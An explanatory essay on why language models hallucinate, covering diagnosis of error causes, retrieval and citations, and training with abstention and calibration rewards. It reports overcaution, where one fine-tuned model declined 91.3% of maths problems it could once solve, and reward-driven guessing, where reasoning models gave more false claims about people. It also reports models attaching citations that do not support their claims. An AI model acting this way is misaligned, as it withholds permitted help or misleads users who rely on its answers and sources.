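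Details in a question can mislead by hinting at the answer. A model told that someone lived near Lublin may guess Lublin. Asking the same question about a made-up person with the same details shows how often the model guesses the true answer from those details alone.

Extra details in a question don't always resolve a model's confusion, even when it knows the relevant facts. For *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate: Testing Reasoning Against Priors* (2026), Hu, Tong and colleagues wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question described a scientist in terms that fitted both, then added a fact that ruled one out, and the model had to choose between the two names. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 without search, each with more and with less reasoning. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%.

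They also asked separately about the decisive fact for each scientist. The model answered both of these questions correctly in 36% to 80% of the errors and got both wrong in at most 5.5%. Missing knowledge still matters. With less reasoning, Gemini's error rate was 2% when it knew both facts and 19% when it didn't. Most of its errors fell in the first group because it knew both facts for 97% of the questions.

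A user who suspects a mix-up should likewise ask about each person separately, and should consider less famous namesakes as well as famous ones, because in every setting the models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. Repeated sampling may miss such confusions too. On Llama 3.1 8B's answers, three uncertainty-based detectors scored between 0.53 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

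Hu and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini helped write the questions, which may have affected its score. The models also had to pick one of two names, whereas a chatbot in ordinary use can abstain or ask which person the user means.

### Offer the true answer among several choices

The list should contain the true city, the false one and two others of the same kind, in a new order each time. A model that often picks the true city after answering the open question wrongly has probably stored the fact. If its choices are spread evenly across the four cities, it probably hasn't. If it keeps picking the false city, this suggests a confusion or a learned falsehood.

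With four options, random picking gives about 5 right answers in 20, and 10 or more only about 1% of the time. But a model may pick the same guess every time, and that guess will sometimes be right. It may also find the right option by recognising that the others are wrong. A good result here therefore needs support from another step.

### Supply a document that contains the fact

Most models will answer correctly when given a document that states the fact, whatever caused the original error. When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, errors disappeared in six of the eight settings and fell to 3.4% or less in the other two. Many of the original errors had occurred although the model knew both facts, so a correct answer with the document doesn't show that the knowledge was missing. But if the model has an obituary that names Lublin and still writes "Gdańsk", a strong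 association in its weights is probably overriding the text.

A document that stops just before the answer, like the passages that Calderon and colleagues used, makes a better test of stored knowledge.

### How common each class is

The studies disagree widely about how many errors models make despite knowing the answer.

| Study | What counted as knowing | Share of errors made despite knowing |
|---|---|---|
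| Simhi and colleagues, 2024 | Six right answers out of six | 5–27% |
| Kim and colleagues | One right answer under any wording, instruction or sampling setting | 62% |
| Ruscio and Thompson | Right first token readable inside the model | 23–43% by one method, 10–16% by all three |
| Hu and colleagues | Right answers about both scientists separately | 36–80% |

The top row is calculated from the published counts and leaves out the few questions with mixed results. Much of the disagreement comes from the definitions, since six right answers out of six is a far stricter requirement than one right answer under any condition. The questions also differ, because Hu and colleagues chose pairs that were easy to confuse, while the quiz questions of 2024 included thousands that the models could not answer. None of these figures gives the share in everyday use. The studies also don't count learned falsehoods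 separately, so a model that has absorbed a myth is usually counted as lacking the fact.

### A worked case

This case and its numbers are invented. A user asks a model, "Where did the teacher Halina Borek die?" and gets the answer "Gdańsk", but according to an obituary she died in Lublin. In 20 new conversations, the model answers Gdańsk 13 times, Warsaw three times, Kraków twice, Lublin once and "I don't know" once. The user then works through the other steps, collecting 20 answers each time.

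| Question | Lublin (true) | Gdańsk | Another city | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 1 | 13 | 5 | 1 |
| Ten rewordings, twice each | 2 | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| With details (born in Radom, taught in a village school, testified against her headmaster) | 14 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Same details, made-up name | 2 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Four choices, original wording | 6 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Four choices, with details | 18 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
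| Obituary supplied | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Thirteen of the answers match, so the model probably isn't guessing at random, and the single answer of "Lublin" could be chance. Rewording the question barely changes the answers, so the original phrasing didn't cause the error. When the user asks which Halina Borek died in Gdańsk, the model describes a violinist in 16 of 20 answers, and a music encyclopedia confirms that the violinist existed and died there. When the user asks which teacher from Radom died in Lublin, the model names Borek only three times, which is inconclusive.

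Adding the details raises the number of correct answers from 1 to 14. With a made-up name, the model answers "Lublin" only twice and mostly abstains or names other cities, so the details alone rarely lead it to the answer. The model has therefore stored where the teacher died, but it usually gives the violinist's place of death when "teacher" is the only word that distinguishes the two people. The diagnosis is entity confusion, which the four-choice results support. The obituary would probably have worked whatever the cause, so that result doesn't help identify it.

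Other results would have changed the diagnosis. If the model had named various cities instead of "Gdańsk" once the details were added, it would probably have lacked the teacher's place of death as well. If it had still answered "Gdańsk", the user should have searched for a published text containing the same mistake about the teacher.

Causes can also combine, so the table below gives only the first remedy to try.

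| Cause | Typical signs | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Answers scatter, or become "I don't know" when the question allows it; choices are close to chance | Supply a source that contains the fact |
| Entity confusion | One wrong answer dominates, is true of someone else and gives way when the question adds details | Put identifying details in the question |
| Failed recall | A rewording, reasoning or a list of choices repeatedly brings out the right answer | Reword the question or let the model reason first |
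| Learned or outdated falsehood | The same wrong answer survives rewording and added details, and also appears in published text | Supply a reliable, recent source that corrects the claim |

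## Reducing errors by giving the model sources

A user can paste Halina Borek's obituary into a chat and ask where she died, but someone who has the obituary seldom needs to ask. With retrieval, software automatically searches for documents that may contain the answer and adds them to the model's input before it writes. The model can then draw on the documents instead of its weights, which should help most when the weights lack the fact or hold an outdated version. But each step between the question and the citation can introduce an error.

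### From question to citation

The model first writes a search query, because a user's own words often make a poor one. For example, "And where was she born?" makes sense only after an earlier message about Borek, so the model has to turn it into something like "Halina Borek teacher birthplace".

A search program then ranks passages by how well they match the query. BM25, an older method that is still common, looks for shared words and gives rare words more weight. Roughly, a word that appears in n of N passages has a weight of ln(N/n). In a collection of a million passages, a surname that appears in 50 would have a weight of 9.9, and the word "teacher" would have a weight of 3.2 if it appeared in 40,000. The full formula also raises a passage's score when a query word is repeated, by less with each repetition, and adjusts for the passage's length. In dense retrieval, a neural network turns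 the query and every passage into lists of numbers, and the program picks the passages whose lists are most similar to the query's. This method can match "born in" with "a native of", although they share no words.

Either method can miss the passage that matters. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a dense retriever built on a small language model put a suitable passage among its top results. The retriever succeeded for 84.3% of the claims in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, but only 70.6% of the questions in Natural Questions, which come from Google searches.

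The software adds the best passages to the input, and the model writes its answer one token at a time, as usual. If the obituary states that Borek was born in Radom, the probability of "Radom" might rise from 0.08 to 0.95. The weights stay the same, so the probability would fall back to 0.08 without the passage.

Many systems also ask the model to cite a source for each claim. The model generates the citation in the same way as the rest of the text, though after a search it can copy the title and web address from its input. A citation therefore doesn't prove that the claim came from the cited source.

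### How the method began

Lewis, Perez and colleagues gave this method its usual name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). Their system searched Wikipedia and combined the answers that each passage made likely. With x for the question, z for a passage and y for the answer, the formula is

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

where the sum covers the highest-ranked passages. Suppose the search gives Borek's obituary a weight of 0.7 and a profile of her namesake, the violinist, a weight of 0.3. If the model would answer "Radom" with a probability of 0.95 from the obituary and 0.05 from the profile, the combined probability is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68. Today's chatbots usually put all the passages into one input and have no such explicit weights, but a passage about the wrong person can still draw the answer away from the right one.

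Shuster, Poff and colleagues applied retrieval to chat systems in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021). Human judges found that the systems with retrieval made up facts much less often than a comparable system without it.

### What search achieves now

On short questions with well-documented answers, search removes most errors. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5-thinking with web search. GPT-5 got 49% of the same questions right in Kalai and colleagues' experiment, presumably without a search tool. Search also reduces errors in biographies. On the FActScore prompts, GPT-5-thinking has a hallucination rate of 3.7% in OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and 1.0% in the companion chart, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

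Fan and colleagues designed a test to stay difficult even when the model can use search. It has 950 opening questions about law, scientific research, medical guidelines and programming. One asks whether a court would admit testimony that, the night before an assault, a mechanic said he was going to visit his mother a thousand miles away. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and every prompt tells the model under test to cite sources for its factual claims.

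A judging program then samples up to five cited claims from each reply and looks up the sources. It checks whether each source exists as described and supports the claim, and counts the claim as hallucinated if either check fails. The rate is the share of sampled claims that fail, with up to 1,500 sampled per subject. For programming, it judges 600 whole replies per model and fails any that installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist, such as a "read_jsonl" function in the pandas library.

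The table compares two models from late 2025 with and without web search. GPT-5.2 reasoned before answering. The figures are percentages of claims, except in programming, where they are percentages of replies.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
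| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

The test counts a true claim as hallucinated if the model cites the wrong paper for it, so an average of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of Opus's statements were false. Without search, the model has to recall authors and titles from its weights. The test measures whether a reader can rely on the citations, which is a stricter standard than whether the claims are true.

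Search halved the average error rate for Opus and cut it by about 29% for GPT-5.2. Nearly all of Opus's improvement came in research and medicine. The rate was slightly higher with search for GPT-5.2 in law and Opus in programming. Both increases could be due to chance, since the standard errors of the differences are about 1.7 and 2.6 percentage points even if we treat every claim or reply as independent.

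Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced both models, and the rates may have fallen. Without search or reasoning, GPT-5 had an average rate of 71.8% and the newer GPT-5.2 had 58.8%.

### Failures before the model starts to write

A chatbot that decides for itself whether to search may answer from its weights when it should have searched. In one of Cohen and colleagues' tests, an ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters could search Wikipedia or answer directly. It searched for 41% of the items from Natural Questions, and its rate of answers without support in the evidence was 21.5%. Without documents, the same model answered only about a quarter of the questions correctly on two other collections, so it probably skipped many searches it needed. Skipping is most likely when the weights strongly favour one answer, as they may when a user asks who the mayor is and a long-serving mayor has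 recently left office.

The search may also return documents about the wrong person. BM25 gives a high score to any passage that contains the rare name "Borek", and the word "teacher" adds little. If the violinist has a hundred pages and the teacher has one, the violinist's pages may fill the top results and leave out the obituary. Even if the search finds text about both people, the model may merge them, as Llama 2 did with the namesakes in Chiang and Lee's test. The Munich case over two publishers with similar names suggests that a commercial search system can make the same mistake. Including a birth date, employer or town in the query improves the ranking and helps the model select the right passages.

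A page about the right person or subject can still be wrong, out of date or written for another country. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks for its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, and examined answers to 22 questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Such errors can come from the model's weights as well as from a web page, and search doesn't correct them if the page it finds is old or covers only England.

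Citation checks don't catch errors in the source itself. If a model accurately reports a mistaken web page and links to it, the claim passes both of Fan and colleagues' checks, because the source exists and supports the claim. A reader has to judge separately whether the source is reliable and recent.

### When stored knowledge overrides the document

Even when the input contains the right passage, the model's weights influence every token it generates. The model can follow a familiar version of a story instead of the text it was given, as GPT-4o did in its answer about Schrödinger's cat.

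Newer models seem to do this rarely when the document is short and clear. Supplying the scientists' profiles eliminated the errors in most settings of Hu and colleagues' test, but those profiles gave the model the decisive fact directly. A web search may return several long pages that mention the fact once, so errors could be more common in ordinary use.

A model is sometimes right to ignore a document. Bang and colleagues give the example of a text that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, where a model needs stored knowledge to detect the error. Training a model to follow its documents more closely therefore reduces errors from outdated stored knowledge, but makes the model more likely to repeat errors in the documents.

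### Citations that do not support the claim

A model can name a real and suitable source, then attach a claim that the source doesn't contain. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the paper that introduced the test. The reference was correct, so a reader who checks only that the paper exists would accept the claim. But SimpleQA's designers required answers that don't change over time, so the paper supports nearly the opposite.

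For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report failures of the two checks separately. Subtracting the claims with a wrong reference from all failures leaves the claims whose reference is right but doesn't support them. The last column gives these as a share of all claims with a right reference.

| Model | Wrong reference, % of all claims | Right reference but no support, % of all claims | No support, % of claims with a right reference |
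|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6 | 45.4 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 24 |
| GPT-5.2, no search | 28.1 | 47.2 | 66 |
| GPT-5.2, search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 49 |

Search made wrong references uncommon for both models. It was much less effective at ensuring that the references supported the claims, especially for GPT-5.2, where about half of the correctly cited sources still did not support the claims they were cited for.

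Fan and colleagues suggest that access to full texts explains part of this. Many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open directly from the search results. A model may then have only a title and a summary, and fill in the details itself. Claude cited encyclopedic sources much more often than GPT, which more often found research papers. Some of Claude's advantage may therefore come from choosing pages it could read. For a medical or scientific question, a research paper might still be the better source for the user if someone reads the full text.

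The judging program also makes mistakes. The team compared its verdicts with those of two postgraduate students on a little over 120 claims from ten replies. The program agreed with the students' consensus on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of judgements about support. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the judgements about support, so people also find some cases hard. This level of disagreement makes the exact rates in the table uncertain, but the gap between 24% and 49% is probably too large for judging errors to explain.

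An earlier checking program, SAFE, reads only the short extracts that a search engine displays. It matched the students' judgements about support on 81.8% of claims, about seven fewer claims than the program that reads full texts. The difference is small, as is the sample, but there is still good reason to read the full text, because an extract can omit the condition or exception that makes a claim false.

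Someone checking a citation by hand should open the source and find the passage that is supposed to support the claim. The passage must concern the same person, place and period, and be as definite as the claim. For example, "The drug may reduce pain in adults" doesn't support "the drug reduces pain". If no passage fits, the claim may still be true, but the citation provides no evidence for it.

Checking early in a conversation helps because the model can copy its own mistakes from earlier replies, just as it would copy from a web page. In law, research and medicine, the share of hallucinated claims rose in later replies, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first reply reappeared later.

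### Models trained without names

Cohen and colleagues tried to keep most factual knowledge out of the model so that it would not compete with the documents. Before pretraining, a program replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other entities with numbered placeholders. "Halina Borek was born in Radom" would become something like "PERSON184 was born in GPE27", where GPE marks cities and countries. A name keeps its placeholder throughout one document, but the numbers have no fixed meaning across documents. The model can therefore learn how sentences about birthplaces work without learning where anyone was born.

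When a user asks a question, the software replaces the names in the question and the retrieved passages, runs the model, and puts the real names back into the answer. The model can't produce a Polish city based on a Polish surname, because the surname isn't in its input.

The team trained pairs of models that differed only in whether their training text contained names, then trained each further on the tests' practice questions. The table shows results for a pair with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens. In the last three rows, both models received passages that BM25 found in Wikipedia.

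| Test | Ordinary model | Knowledgeless model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple facts (LAMA), no documents | 27.3% | 2.1% |
| Natural Questions | 35.7% | 44.9% |
| TriviaQA | 52.8% | 63.4% |
| FEVER | 79.6% | 84.2% |

The knowledgeless model recalled almost nothing but used documents better than the ordinary model. It also abstained on 19% of Natural Questions, compared with 11% for the ordinary model. Cohen and colleagues report relative gains of 20–25%, which is about right for Natural Questions and TriviaQA, but the gain on FEVER was only 6%. Other ways of altering the training text, such as hiding random words, helped only slightly, so removing names seems to matter in itself.

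When the knowledgeless model could choose whether to search, it searched for 49% of the TriviaQA questions but scored 61.7%. A model with almost no stored facts should rarely be right without searching, so a score this far above 49% is hard to reconcile with the other results. The score may cover only the questions the model answered, or the model may have learned more than the tests without documents showed.

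The table's first row shows the main drawback, which is that such a model needs a document for questions that any current chatbot answers at once, and fails whenever the search fails. It also has little basis for noticing that a document is wrong. If someone asks about the Olympics and the search returns the page that places them on Mars, the model would probably answer "Mars". Writing a good query also often takes background knowledge, such as which newspaper would have covered a teacher in Radom.

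The placeholders also cause problems. The program that finds names missed about 13% of them in a sample of the training text. It gives "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" different placeholders, so the model has to infer that both names refer to the same man. Two people called Halina Borek would presumably get the same placeholder, so the method would not help the model distinguish between them.

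The largest of these models had 3 billion parameters, and no model trained on more than 20 billion tokens. The experiments show that a small model can rely more on documents if it has learned fewer facts, but not that a developer could build a useful general assistant this way. A developer could instead keep an ordinary model and train it to rely on good evidence over its own recall.

### Searching always or only when unsure

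Search takes time and money, and a bad page can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Whether to search depends on how much it is likely to help. Let q be the probability that the model is right without searching and r the probability that it is right after searching. A right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs L points, and the search itself costs k points. Leaving abstention aside, searching has the higher expected score when

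q < r − k / (1 + L)

Suppose search gives the right answer 90% of the time and each search deducts 0.05 points. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the model should search whenever its chance of being right without searching is below 85%. With a penalty of 9 points, the threshold rises to 89.5%. A larger penalty justifies searching more often, but no penalty justifies searching when the model is already more reliable than the search results, as it may be on national capitals.

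Some evidence suggests that searching selectively can work. Cohen and colleagues' ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 1 to 3 points higher when it chose whether to search than when it always received passages, although it searched on at most 41% of the questions in any test. But the gain may have come from better queries, because the model wrote its own queries only when it had the choice.

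The rule needs a good estimate of q, but the model's confidence is least useful for some of the errors that search could fix. A model can confidently name a former mayor as the current one or give the wrong place of death for the violinist. In a separate test of 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models abstained more readily on invented artworks and research papers than on real but little-known ones, where they tended to guess. A model that searches only when it doesn't recognize a name would therefore search for things that don't exist and guess about things it could have found.

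The kind of question is therefore a better first test of whether to search than the model's confidence. A chatbot should search whenever the answer may have changed, concerns a little-known person or needs a citation, and use its confidence to decide whether to search for other questions. If it finds nothing about a little-known person, it should decline to answer, since its training text probably contained little about them either.

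## Reducing errors through training

Post-training largely determines whether a chatbot declines to answer when a search finds nothing. Developers can use this stage to teach a model to abstain, but if they do it badly, the model can get facts wrong that it used to get right.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Developers write or collect thousands of example answers for supervised fine-tuning, and some of these contain facts that the model never learned in pretraining. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied how such examples affect the rest of a model's knowledge, using Google's PaLM 2-S and questions built from Wikidata. Before fine-tuning, they had the model answer each question 170 times, using ten different prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if no answer was right. About 36% of the facts were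 unknown.

They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets of different kinds of facts and tested it on new questions. The model always answered, so any fall in accuracy means more wrong answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent after 5 to 10 passes through the examples, when results were best, and after 50 passes.

| Facts in the training examples | All test questions, 5–10 passes | All test questions, 50 passes | Facts reliably known beforehand, 5–10 passes | Facts reliably known beforehand, 50 passes |
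|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Reliably known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Known, but not reliably | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

After long training on unknown facts, the model got right only 55.8% of the facts it had reliably known before. The damage came late because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. The damage also spread to other kinds of question. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies. In a linear fit, accuracy was about 0.7 points higher for each tenth of the training set made up of known facts the model had learned, and about 0.8 points lower for each tenth made up of unknown facts it had learned.

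A developer can avoid most of the harm by stopping training early or removing the unknown facts from the fine-tuning data. Gekhman and colleagues mention that Meta matched the fine-tuning examples for Llama 3 to what the model had learned in pretraining. Their own experiment tested one model on short questions, so the size of the effect may differ for other models and tasks.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model trained on questions whose answers it never learned can do no better than a "blind guess" that suits all of those examples on average, and that it then makes the same kind of guess on any unfamiliar question. Llama 2 7B was tested on multiple-choice questions. When the right answers to the unfamiliar training questions were half B and half C, the model's answers to unfamiliar test questions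 also moved towards that split. It still favoured the right letters on familiar questions.

There may be a second mechanism. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), earlier work found that when a model has just learned a name as an answer, it also becomes more likely to produce that name in unrelated contexts.

### Labelling questions by what the model knows

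If the unfamiliar training examples determine how a model guesses on unfamiliar questions, a developer can change the guess by relabeling those examples. Kang and colleagues replaced the answers to unfamiliar quiz questions with "I don't know", and the model abstained more often as test questions became less familiar. When they gave the same number of "I don't know" labels to random questions, abstention no longer depended on familiarity. The labels therefore have to match the questions that are unfamiliar to the particular model, and a set made for one model may not suit another.

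Gekhman and colleagues tried the same relabelling on a training set in which half the facts were unknown. Without relabelling, the model got 43% of the test questions right and 57% wrong. With it, the model answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Of all the test questions, it therefore got 36% right, got 22% wrong and abstained on 41%. Relabelling reduced right answers by 7 percentage points and wrong answers by 35.

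An earlier method, *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), keeps the right answer in every example and adds a statement of confidence. The model first answers each training question once. If its answer is right, the example ends with "I am sure", and otherwise with "I am unsure". A single attempt is a crude test because a lucky guess counts as knowledge. The unsure examples also contain the kind of unknown facts that Gekhman and colleagues warn about, but Zhang and colleagues made only one pass through them, which probably limited the harm.

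The researchers measured R-Tuning by average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 68.9 with R-Tuning and 51.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. The gains were uneven, and on one set of questions from subjects outside the training data, the 7-billion-parameter version scored lower with R-Tuning (74.6) than with ordinary fine-tuning (78.1).

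The main risk of training a model on "I don't know" labels is that it learns to abstain too readily. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on factual questions with their own version of R-Tuning, which labelled a question "I don't know" if all 256 attempts at it had failed. Before this training, the model solved 83.0% of a set of school mathematics problems. Afterwards, it solved 2.4% and declined to answer 91.3%.

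### Scoring abstentions separately

Wei and colleagues use a simple rule to score the model's answers in reinforcement learning:

- right answer: +1
- abstention: 0
- wrong answer: −1

This creates the same incentive as a test with a one-point penalty. If a model is 40% sure of an answer, guessing scores −0.2 on average and abstaining scores 0. For comparison, Wei and colleagues also trained models with a two-way rule that gives −1 to everything except a right answer. Guessing still scores −0.2 on average, but abstaining now scores −1, so the model should guess.

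The training algorithm samples a group of answers to the same question instead of computing these expectations. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is called the advantage, and answers with a positive advantage become more likely. A group of ten answers might contain five abstentions, two correct answers and three wrong ones.

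| Answer | Number | Reward, three-way rule | Advantage, three-way rule | Reward, two-way rule | Advantage, two-way rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | +1 | +1.57 | +1 | +2.00 |
| Abstention | 5 | 0 | +0.14 | −1 | −0.50 |
| Wrong | 3 | −1 | −1.29 | −1 | −0.50 |

Under the two-way rule, training suppresses abstentions and wrong answers equally. Under the three-way rule, abstentions gain slightly and the five attempts lose slightly overall (2 × 1.57 − 3 × 1.29 ≈ −0.7). If three of the five attempts had been right instead of two, the signs would reverse and the model would learn to answer more often. In either case, training reinforces right answers most, so the model can also learn to answer more accurately.

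Wei and colleagues trained on one collection of questions and tested on that collection and three others, with and without retrieved documents. The table shows the averages for Llama 3.1 8B, as percentages of all questions. Abstentions make up the remainder after right and wrong answers.

| Training | Documents supplied | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | No | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
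| Two-way rule | No | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Three-way rule | No | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| None beyond the released model | Yes | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Two-way rule | Yes | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Three-way rule | Yes | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

The fair comparison is between the two rules, since both models had extra training. With documents, the three-way rule led to 7.8 percentage points fewer right answers and 28.9 points fewer wrong ones than the other rule, or nearly four fewer wrong answers for each right answer lost. The model therefore abstained on some questions it could have answered. A second model, Qwen 2.5 7B, also gave fewer right answers after training. Without documents, its right answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6%, while its wrong ones fell from 61.4% to 12.9%.

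Most of the abstentions do seem warranted. On a set of hard questions that almost none of the methods got right, the three-way model abstained 84.5% of the time, while the two-way model answered nearly all of them wrongly. The three-way model still solved 84.6% of the school mathematics problems and declined 2.7%.

A developer can make the model more or less cautious by changing the reward for abstaining. If that reward is r, guessing is worth more than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of r with Llama 3.1 8B, using documents and the collection they had trained on.

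| Reward for abstaining | Chance of being right above which guessing pays | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

The conclusion that a reward of zero for abstaining is best comes from comparing the models by right answers minus wrong ones, a score that also gives zero for an abstention. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the most cautious model scores highest, by 51.6 to 49.2. The experiment shows that a developer can choose how cautious a model is, but it doesn't show which setting is correct.

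### Rewarding true claims in longer texts

A biography needs a reward that scores each claim separately, because the model may get only half of the facts right. Kang and colleagues gave +2 for each claim rated as supported by FActScore and −3 for each one that was not. Under this rule, including a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim has more than a 60% chance of being true.

FActScore was too slow to run on every text during training, so the researchers trained a second model to predict its scores. This reward model can also be wrong about obscure subjects. It does the most harm when it scores a false claim as true, because the model writing the biographies then learns to write more such claims. The researchers trained a first version on texts by GPT-3.5, which included true claims that the reward model could not verify, so it learned to give high scores to unfamiliar claims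 in general. They trained a second version on texts by Llama 2 7B, the same model the reward model was built on. Unfamiliar claims in those texts were mostly false, so this version learned to give them low scores.

| Training | Claims supported, biographies | Claims supported, film and book plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, first reward model | 53% | 54% |
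| Reinforcement learning, second reward model | 64% | 80% |

With the second reward model, the biography-writing model made far fewer false claims than after fine-tuning alone and at least as many true ones, so the improvement did not come just from shorter texts. Its texts did become vaguer on obscure subjects. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the model with fine-tuning alone made up a yellow dog that lived with a boy named Jimmy, whereas the model with the second reward wrote one sentence about short films with puppets.

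Preference training uses checked claims without a numerical reward. A developer samples two biographies of the same person, checks both, and trains the model to make the better-supported one more likely relative to the other. Like training with a numerical reward, this method depends on the checker's accuracy. FActScore accepts a claim that is true of a namesake, so training on its scores doesn't penalize a model for confusing Halina Borek the teacher with Halina Borek the violinist.

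### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of teaching a model when to abstain, a developer can train it to attach an accurate probability to each answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model write an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1. With a = 1 for a right answer and a = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

a − (c − a)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c². This is highest at c = p, where it equals p². A model that is 40% sure can therefore expect the following:

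| Stated confidence | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 |
| 40% | 0.16 |
| 90% | −0.09 |
| 100% | −0.20 |

Because p² rises with p, the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. An absurd answer with a confidence of zero is perfectly calibrated but scores 0, while an answer that has a 40% chance of being right, given with 40% confidence, scores 0.16 on average. Some other rules favor the absurd answer. With a logarithmic penalty, for example, the 40% answer scores 0.4 − 0.67 = −0.27 on average, which is worse than 0.

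Damani and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. Two paragraphs were needed to answer each question. A third of the questions came with both, a third with only one, and a third with neither. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so an error of 0.37 means a gap of 37 percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error, same kind | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
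|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with the confidence term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The confidence term barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions. On other tests the error was still 21 points, too large for anyone to rely on a stated confidence of 80%. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration on those tests worse than it had been before training.

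A model can also have a low calibration error and still be of little use. One that writes "10%" after every statement and is right 10% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but this doesn't help the reader tell its true statements from its false ones. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a similar reward sharply reduced confident wrong answers and slightly raised accuracy. However, the Qwen model in the study mostly stated low confidence, while a Llama model used a wider range. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by having the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

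This kind of training does not remove false statements by itself, because the reader or the software around the model still has to act on the number.

### The record of reasoning models

Reasoning models learn mostly through rewards for right answers, and an early generation of them made more false statements about people than its predecessor. In April 2025, OpenAI published results on PersonQA, its test of facts about people, for the new models o3 and o4-mini and the older o1. OpenAI did not say whether both published rates are shares of all questions. The last two columns assume that they are, which is consistent with the figures.

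| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Wrong, of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

OpenAI attributed o4-mini's result to its size, since smaller models know less. It said that o3 makes more claims overall, both right and wrong, and that more research was needed to find the cause. On the assumption above, the share of questions given a definite answer was 29 percentage points higher for o3 than for o1, with right answers up 12 points and wrong answers up 17. Only about 41% of the extra answers were right, which fits the view that the rewards encouraged guessing, but o1 and o3 also differed in other ways.

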